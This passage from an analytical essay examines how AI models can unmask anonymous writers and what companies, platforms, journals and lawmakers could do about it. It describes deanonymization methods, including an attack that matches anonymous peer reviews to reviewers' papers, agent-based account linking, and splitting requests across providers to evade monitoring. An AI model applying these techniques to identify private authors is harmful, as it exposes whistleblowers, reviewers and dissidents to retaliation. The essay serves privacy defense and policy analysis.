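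If Claude's output names a worker and leads to a recommendation to discipline or dismiss them, a qualified person also has to review it, and the employer has to tell the worker that AI played a part. The worker could then at least challenge the evidence. But an employer acting in bad faith could use the name to find another reason to dismiss the worker and never mention the model.

OpenAI and Google have had broader rules. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbade people to monitor, profile or distribute others' private information without permission. The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy forbade tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but allowed educational, documentary, scientific and artistic exceptions. Neither rule settles whether a user may ask who wrote a single anonymous text.

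Anthropic announced its current policy on October 8, 2026, and the policy took effect on November 12. It can't be a response to the paper by Desai and colleagues, which is dated December 1. Desai and colleagues had notified Anthropic and OpenAI beforehand, but they don't report a reply from either company.

Anthropic's rule depends on the user's purpose, which is sensible for a contract but hard for a model to apply. Suppose a user pastes in a complaint and asks only who wrote it. The request doesn't show whether the user plans to thank the author or fire them. The decision to refuse then has to be based on the kind of text, unless the company knows more about the user.

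### Refusing all requests or only some

Refusing every request is the simplest rule, because the model doesn't have to judge the text or the user, and the company can easily test whether it complies. The rule would stop the model from naming the wrong person as well as the right one. But students could no longer ask who wrote a famous poem, and researchers would find it harder to measure the danger of unmasking. The rule would also fail wherever the model applied it inconsistently, as Fable 5.2's results in Claude Code and through the API show. Users who were refused could also try another company's model.

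A company could instead have the model refuse only when the author is a private person. The model could then still answer most literary and historical questions, but it would refuse some legitimate searches for private people, such as a genealogist's. The main weakness of this rule is that the model has to recognize the author before applying it, so the refusal may reveal who the author is. For example, a manager might ask whether Anna wrote a complaint, and the model might decline to discuss a private person. If the manager then asks about Ben and the model answers that the style doesn't match, the manager has good reason to suspect Anna.

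The rule also protects the wrong people. Most writers a model can name from memory have a large public record. About 90% of Opus 5.5's correct answers were for writers whose familiarity it rated 1.5 or higher. A prominent professor is a public figure, but still needs protection when reviewing a rival's paper anonymously.

A better rule would depend on the text. A model could freely discuss published work that carries a name, and anything by authors who died long ago. It would decline to say who wrote a text that looks like a complaint, a private message, a confidential review or a post from a pseudonymous account, and it would use the same words whether or not it recognized the author. It would also have to decline to rule people out, or a manager looking for the writer of a complaint could work through the staff list by elimination. Journalists and investigators would lose some legitimate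 answers. The rule would fail mainly when the model misjudged the text, since an anonymous essay can look exactly like a signed one, and a user can easily remove the heading that shows where it appeared.

A model could also describe the author without giving a name. An editor might learn that an unsigned letter is probably by a speaker of British English with medical training, which could be enough to decide whether to take it seriously. A description would not satisfy someone who needs a name, such as a historian settling a disputed attribution.

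A good description can reveal almost as much as a name. According to Fable 5.2, one argument in the *Nature Sustainability* review narrowed the candidates to a few specialists, and a search engine could then identify the author. A description can also lead to the wrong person. A Techdirt reader asked Claude about one of his own comments. Claude placed him among critics of technology who care about civil liberties, and said the style was closest to that of Mike Masnick, the site's founder, or someone who reads him heavily. The description was good, since the commenter had read the site for more than 15 years, but someone in a hurry might have remembered only Masnick's name.

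A safe description of an author would have to be broad, such as "probably a native English speaker," which exposes hardly anyone. "A nurse at a small rural hospital" might fit only three people.

### Checking who is asking

Companies could reserve author identification for professionals who prove who they are. Anthropic already offers verified access to some restricted functions in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and it could extend this to forensic linguists, literary scholars and people who investigate fake accounts. These professionals could then keep doing work that a general refusal would prevent.

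Verification also intrudes on privacy. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes a process in which a small group of users who want to appeal after their accounts are flagged may have to provide a passport or driver's license, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. An outside company, Persona, handles the checks. A similar process for author identification would be awkward for a dissident who wants to know whether a model recognizes an unpublished essay. Freelance journalists and amateur historians might also struggle to show that they qualify.

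Verification fails mainly when a real professional has a bad purpose. Barclays' security staff could presumably have proved that they were corporate investigators, and a police officer in a country that imprisons people for satire could presumably prove their job too. To offer much protection, a verification program would have to approve individual projects and keep records that an independent person could check.

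A company that monitors accounts can judge users by what they do instead of who they are. Under Anthropic's policy, staff monitor for violations and may warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. A company could leave alone a user who tests one essay and stop a user who asks who wrote each of 500 forum comments. Most legitimate users would hardly notice the monitoring, but researchers and investigators who handle many texts would have to explain what they are doing.

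But monitoring means examining texts that people want to keep private. A whistleblower who asks a chatbot to check the grammar of a complaint may not want the AI company's staff to read it. Monitoring also comes too late when a manager needs only one request to identify an employee, because closing the manager's account afterwards doesn't undo that. Monitoring is therefore a much better defense against mass searches than against a search for one person.

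### Removing names from training data

All of these measures leave the model able to identify authors by their style. A company could instead remove usernames and other personal data before training, so that the model has fewer chances to learn whose writing has which habits. If this worked, it would protect people however a user tried to identify them, and the model would have less to reveal if a safeguard failed.

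There is some reason to expect it to help. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over a year, but 2% of those by users with none. For each ICML reviewer, Desai and colleagues counted how often the person's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, a public collection of training text. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with how reliably Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer, compared with 0.13 for the reviewer's number of published papers. The correlation is modest, and Dolma only stands in for Anthropic's undisclosed data, but the result fits the idea that a model identifies people more reliably when it has seen their names more often in training.

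GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly better than Opus 5.5 at naming story authors but much worse on Reddit. This might happen if a company kept bylines in its training data but removed usernames, or if it trained on less of Reddit, and there is no evidence showing which explanation is right. A cleaner experiment would be to train two small models on the same forum posts, one with usernames and one without, and compare how many authors each could identify.

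Removing usernames from forum pages would affect ordinary users very little, but removing all bylines would affect them much more, because people reasonably expect a model to know who wrote a famous novel or a scientific paper. A company would probably keep those names, so many writers, such as the ICML reviewers, would still be identifiable from their signed work.

The main weakness of removing authors' names from training data is that names appear in many places besides the byline. Other users address someone by name in replies, and people mention their own accounts. Even perfect removal wouldn't stop a model from comparing two texts that a user supplies or searching the web for facts, and it would affect only models that a company has yet to train.

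### Attacks made of harmless steps

Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block misuse, because account linking divides into tasks that each resemble ordinary work, such as summarizing profiles and searching for and ranking possible matches. A recruiter might summarize a profile, and a company cleaning up its customer records might ask whether two entries describe the same person. A model that refused all such requests would be much less useful.

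This objection is strong against refusals that judge one message at a time, but weaker against account monitoring, which can take a whole series of requests into account. Monitoring could detect, for example, that a user had summarized 10,000 strangers' comments and then matched them with professional profiles, even though each summary would be unremarkable on its own. The monitoring system would still confuse some attackers with recruiters or academics, so a person should look at the evidence before closing an account. An attacker could also hide the pattern from any single provider by dividing the work between several companies or running the search on a private computer.

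Refusals may still stop less careful attackers. When Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 interviews with scientists, it refused or abstained in 22 cases. They don't count refusals and abstentions separately, so some of those scientists may have been impossible to find.

The objection hardly applies when a model is asked to name an author from memory, because the whole attack is one question. If a manager asks who wrote a complaint, the purpose is explicit, and the model can decline without also refusing to summarize text or run searches.

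### Open-weight models

If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run the model where the company can't monitor it and retrain it to stop refusing. It may therefore seem pointless for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models to refuse.

The objection is premature for single texts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tested on human authors, named the right author of the ICML reviews about a tenth as often as Fable 5.2 did. Someone forced to switch to it from Fable 5.2 would lose most of the right names and get many more wrong ones.

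Some open models can probably do better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though. In the same study, models had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text's prose. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 71% of the time, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was right 83%. Nobody has reported how many human authors Kimi K3.1 Pro can name. Wen and Li also showed, using invented interviews, that open models do better when a text contains facts about the writer.

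Refusals by the leading companies therefore protect authors only temporarily. Even temporary protection is valuable to someone who files a complaint at work, because an employer is most likely to retaliate in the weeks afterward, while the author still works there. But a dissident may need years of protection. An essay posted in 2026 will still be online, or in somebody's archive, when an open model can do what Fable 5.2 does now, and no company will then be able to refuse to name its author.

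## What could platforms, conferences and lawmakers do?

When AI companies' refusals to identify pseudonymous writers no longer protect them, platforms, conferences and lawmakers can still offer some protection. A forum can limit who copies its posts, and a conference can decide how much of its peer review to publish. Lawmakers can punish people who act on a writer's suspected identity, whichever model supplied the name.

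### Limits on copying

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast a program can fetch posts, detect scraping (automated copying), and restrict bulk exports. A platform could also hide users' post histories, make posts expire, or attach conditions when it licenses posts for AI training.

| Measure | Linking thousands of accounts | Investigating one account | Recognition from an existing model's memory |
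|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and scraping detection | Slower and more expensive | Little effect, because reading a few hundred comments looks normal | No effect |
| No bulk exports | The searcher has to collect posts page by page | Little effect | No effect |
| Hidden post histories | Little effect on anyone with a copy of the site | Slower, because the posts are scattered | No effect |
| Expiring posts | Fewer posts to compare, unless someone saved them | Fewer facts to combine | No effect |
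| License terms for AI training | No effect | No effect | No effect, but later models may know users less well |

The last column is discouraging because existing models have already been trained on the old posts, and anyone who can read a new comment can paste it into a chatbot.

Against mass linking, though, limits on copying can help a lot. They keep some accounts out of the searcher's hands, and they also make the searcher's results less reliable. Lermen and colleagues give the formula

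precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR]

Here π is the share of the people sought who have an account in the searcher's collection. For those people, TPR is how often the program picks the right account, and FMR is how often it picks a wrong one. FPIR is how often it picks an account for somebody who has none in the collection. Suppose TPR is 40%, FMR is 2% and FPIR is 1%. If everyone sought has an account in the collection, 95% of the matches are correct. That figure drops to 78% if one person in ten has an account there, and to 28% if one in 100 does.

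A searcher can compensate by keeping only the surest matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had an account in the pool, a version of their method would still find at least 9% of those people at 90% precision. The estimate is shaky because it holds only if the program picks a wrong account for no more than about one in a million people who have none, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such people. Even with no errors among those 5,000, the true error rate could be as high as six in 10,000, in which case more than 98% of the matches would be wrong.

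### What Reddit is doing

Reddit is adopting several of these limits, mainly to stop AI companies from taking its data without paying. According to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026), Reddit set November 13, 2026 as the end date for its RSS feeds, which let software follow new posts without logging in. In March 2027 it will close public access to its Data API, the interface that bots and research tools use. Partners with written agreements are exempt.

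Reddit also wants most people to log in before they browse. Logged-out visitors made up 59% of its daily audience in the third quarter of 2026, as Oberoi (2026) reports in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*. The front page and posts reached through a shared link or a search engine will stay open. A login requirement makes it easier to notice an account that reads 50,000 profiles, but someone investigating a single user can still log in.

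These changes come late for existing users. The blogger Nick Heer complains in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (2026) that the big AI companies have already scraped everything they could reach. Licensing doesn't obviously protect users either. Google and OpenAI both have licenses for Reddit's data. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly copying the site without one, which Anthropic disputed, yet Anthropic's models were the best at naming Reddit users in the tests by Desai and colleagues. A license could require the buyer to replace usernames with random codes before training and to leave out posts that users have since deleted, but it binds only companies that sign it.

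Reddit may struggle in court to stop companies from scraping its posts. Masnick and Cushing point out on Techdirt that Reddit's users, not Reddit, hold the copyright in their posts. Reddit has sued the search company Perplexity and SerpApi, a firm that copies Google's results, for obtaining Reddit posts through Google. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a similar suit by Google over the scraping of its results, though Google may file again.

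Reddit has also let users hide their histories since June 2025. According to *New Reddit setting lets users hide subreddit activity* (Çelebi, 2025), users can hide all their posts and comments or only those in certain communities, but everything is visible by default. Social Media Today reports that moderators can see a user's full history for 28 days after the user posts in their community. Hidden posts remain in the communities where the user wrote them, according to Make Tech Easier's *Easily Curate Your Reddit Profile to Hide Posts, Comments, and NSFW Activities*. They still carry the username, so a program with a copy of those communities can reassemble the history.

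A forum could prevent that by giving each user a new random name in every thread. The names must be random because the forum Economics Job Market Rumors derived its names from users' internet addresses, and researchers cited by Lermen and colleagues recovered the addresses from the names for 66% of posts.

Closing an archive makes work harder for people who study it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) complained that Reddit's earlier API restrictions, which were aimed at large AI companies, had affected "a host of tools, projects, and archives" built for public interest research. In August 2025 Reddit also began blocking the Internet Archive from saving anything but its homepage, according to a Verge report quoted by the developer Simon Willison. This makes deletion more effective because fewer copies survive, but it also prevents journalists and historians from checking what a deleted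 post said. Independent tests of whether new models can name Reddit users will also become harder, because researchers need fresh comments to run them.

Rate limits with an exception for vetted researchers seem better than closing the API to everyone without a contract. They would slow down most mass linking while hindering research much less.

### Peer review

Conferences could stop publishing their lists of reviewers, since the public list raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on ICML reviews from 55% to 76%. Reviewers would lose some public credit for unpaid work, although a conference could give them private certificates instead. But many large conferences require authors to review, so the list of accepted papers would still reveal many of the reviewers' names.

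*ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) describes an attack that exploits that requirement. A program takes an anonymous review and searches the other submissions for the reviewer's own paper. It scores how closely the review matches each paper's title, abstract and author reply to reviewers, in both technical content and writing style. A language model then rereads the 20 best candidates. Wang and Luo tested the attack on signed reviews from the F1000 publishing platform, with the names removed.

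The test used 298 reviews, typically with about 414 candidate papers each. The program ranked the reviewer's own paper first 34.6% of the time and in the top ten 63.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 5.3% by chance. With a stronger language model, it ranked the right paper first 56.4% of the time. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the signed reviews were already public and the language models could have trained on them. Every reviewer in the test also had a paper among the candidates, which isn't true of every conference reviewer. A correct match points to all of a paper's authors, but a published reviewer list would let a searcher rule out some of them.

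A conference could also have a model rewrite every review before the authors see it. Reviewers would have to check the result, because changing "the proof is wrong" to "the proof could be clearer" might get a bad paper accepted. Rewriting would remove some stylistic clues to the reviewer's identity, but Wang and Luo report that their attack still worked after AI had suppressed such clues. In Desai and colleagues' tests, rewriting only partly protected reviewers. AI-generated reviews hid them much better, but a review that a chatbot wrote from scratch may contain very little of the expert judgment that authors want.

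In open reviewing, reviewers sign their reports, so there is nobody to unmask. In a randomized trial at the *British Medical Journal* in the 1990s, signing made no significant difference to the quality of reviews, but 35% of the people asked to sign declined to review, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. Junior researchers have the most to fear from signing. After a flaw in the software behind ICLR 2026 exposed the names of authors, reviewers and senior reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions, about 45% of the total, there were reports of harassment, intimidation and attempted bribery.

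Some journals now publish reviews without requiring reviewers to sign them. *Nature* has done this automatically for new papers it accepts since June 2025. Readers can learn a lot from these reports, but leaving off a name offers weak protection, since Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 78% of signed reports from *Nature* and its sister journals. Keeping the reports private would stop outsiders from running them through a model, but the paper's authors would still receive them and are the most likely to hold a grudge. A journal that publishes reports should at least tell reviewers about this risk before they agree to write one.

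Double-blind review also hides authors from reviewers, and a journal can do even less to protect that anonymity, because reviewers have to know what a paper is about. In Gloire and Mitra's test with five candidates, Qwen2.5-72B's shortlist of about two names included the right author for 66% of medical papers and 58% of computer science papers. A journal can forbid reviewers from asking a chatbot who wrote a paper, but it would rarely find out if they did.

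### Interviews and other text data

Outsiders matched some of Anthropic's interviews to scientists even though the names had been removed, because the remaining facts could together identify a person. Lermen and colleagues cite an estimate that 87% of Americans have a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender.

Publishers of tables can protect people with k-anonymity, which means making the columns that could identify someone less precise until every row matches at least k − 1 others in those columns. For example, they might replace full birth dates with birth years. Interviews have no columns to adjust, and a standard list of details to remove would miss some that could identify a speaker, such as a scientist's remark about a broken centrifuge in a lab above a bakery.

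Lermen and colleagues suggest studying, before a dataset is released, whether AI agents can identify the people in it. The publisher can do this far better than outsiders because it knows who the participants are. It would give each edited transcript to an agent with web access, ask for the person's name several times, and check the answers against its records. If the agent named someone correctly, staff would find the details that gave the person away, remove them or make them less specific, and run the test again.

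At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, running the agent once on all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews would have cost at most $5,000. Testing only a sample would save little money and could miss people who can be identified. If the agent identified nobody in 300 transcripts, the true rate could still be 1%, or about 12 people in the full set.

A dataset that passes a re-identification test today may fail against next year's models, and nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. Participants should know this before they consent. Enough editing would make almost any interview safe to release, but might also remove what made it worth reading. For sensitive interviews, a publisher could instead keep the text on its own computers and let approved researchers analyze it there.

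### Data protection law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A platform that holds a user's email address can usually identify the user, so the user's posts are personal data for the platform. Whether they are also personal data for an outsider depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, considering cost, time and available technology (Recital 26).

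The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to IP addresses in *Breyer* (2016). It held that a visitor's IP address was personal data for a website operator who had a legal way to learn the visitor's identity with the internet provider's help. The address would not be personal data if identifying the visitor took disproportionate effort.

*EDPS v SRB* (2025) is closer to the case of an anonymous author. An EU agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The court held that opinions relate to the people who express them, but that coded comments are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient could realistically find out who wrote them.

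Asking a chatbot one question is hardly a disproportionate effort, so a pseudonymous post by a prolific writer may be personal data for anyone who can use Fable 5.2, while a similar post by someone who has published nothing may not be. A new model could also turn old posts into personal data as soon as it is released. Neither judgment specifies how reliable the identification has to be, so it is unclear whether a model that is right 31% of the time would be enough.

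The model's guess is an easier case. Under EU regulators' 2007 guidance on the concept of personal data, information doesn't have to be true to qualify, so a wrong guess is still personal data about the person named. A European employer who asks a model who wrote a complaint therefore needs a legal basis and has to take reasonable steps to ensure the answer is accurate. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, which may cover someone who asks out of curiosity and keeps the answer private, but it wouldn't cover posting the name online for anyone to read.

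An employer who dismisses a worker because of a model's guess at who wrote a text may also break the GDPR's general ban on significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A court might treat a name given with a stated confidence of 90% the same way.

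The companies that train the models have obligations too. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data through queries is insignificant. A model that names thousands of reviewers probably couldn't meet that standard. If it doesn't, the company can't avoid the GDPR by arguing that the model contains no personal data, though this alone doesn't make the model illegal.

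In the United Kingdom, section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organization that de-identified it. The maximum penalty is a fine. The Act provides defenses for re-identification done to prevent crime, for journalism or academic work in the public interest, or to test whether the de-identification works.

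The offense fits interview transcripts and anonymous reviews much better than pseudonymous accounts. An organization that removes names from transcripts has clearly de-identified them, but when a Reddit user hides their own identity behind the name "saltmarsh", arguably nobody has de-identified anything. The offense probably doesn't cover a wrong guess either, because the text remains unidentified. Parliament could extend the offense to pseudonyms people choose for themselves, but it would need to keep the exception for journalism.

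### Anonymous speech in US courts

The US Constitution's First Amendment protects anonymous speech, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), a case about unsigned leaflets. When a company sues an unknown online critic, it usually asks a court to make the platform or internet provider reveal the critic's name. Many courts use one of two tests to decide whether to do so.

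Under *Dendrite v. Doe* (New Jersey, 2001), the company must try to notify the critic, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for each part of its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the critic's right to stay anonymous. *Doe v. Cahill* (Delaware, 2005) drops the separate weighing step but still requires notice and enough evidence to survive summary judgment, which ends weak cases before trial.

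Both tests apply only when someone asks a court to force disclosure, so an AI's guess bypasses them. A company that gets a name from a chatbot can sue that person directly and then ask under oath whether they wrote the post. Judges could close part of this gap by applying the *Dendrite* test before the defendant has to answer that question. This wouldn't help a suspect whose employer fires them without going to court.

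Laws against retaliation are more useful here because they apply however the employer found the name. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report wrongdoing anonymously and are later identified, if they meet its other conditions. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a police department demoted an officer because it thought he supported a candidate for mayor. The US Supreme Court held that he could sue even though the department was mistaken, because what mattered was its motive.

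That case involved a government employer, and the First Amendment doesn't restrict private employers. Lawmakers could give the same protection to private employees whose employers wrongly suspect them of whistleblowing. More people will need this protection as more managers ask chatbots to identify anonymous writers.

### Stylometry as evidence

Courts have accepted comparisons of writing style more readily as a reason to investigate than as proof of authorship. A search warrant requires only probable cause, and the FBI used similarities between Ted Kaczynski's letters and the Unabomber's manifesto to get one for his cabin. A judge later upheld the search, which had produced physical evidence.

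At trial, US federal judges have to decide whether an expert's method is reliable. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), they consider whether anyone has tested it, whether it has a known error rate and whether other experts accept it. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge in New Jersey let an FBI agent point out similarities between the defendant's writing and anonymous letters, but not testify that the defendant had written them.

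British courts have also heard such evidence. At the 2008 trial of David Hodgson for the murder of Jenny Nicholl, the linguist Malcolm Coulthard compared text messages sent from Nicholl's phone after she disappeared with earlier messages by Nicholl and Hodgson. He found the later messages closer to Hodgson's style than to hers, and the jury convicted Hodgson on this and other evidence. Comparing two known writers is far easier than identifying an author who could be anyone.

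A model's answer from memory would be hard to admit under *Daubert*, because no single error rate holds for every text and author, and nobody can inspect the writing the model relied on. A lawyer who has a suspect would do better to hire an expert to compare the disputed text with known writing by the suspect and other plausible authors. The other side could then check the comparison.

Someone might also try to submit a chatbot's answer in court without an expert witness. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published a draft rule for comment, Rule 707, that would hold machine-generated evidence submitted this way to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. Companies' internal disciplinary hearings have no such rule, and a manager may ask for no evidence beyond the chatbot's answer.
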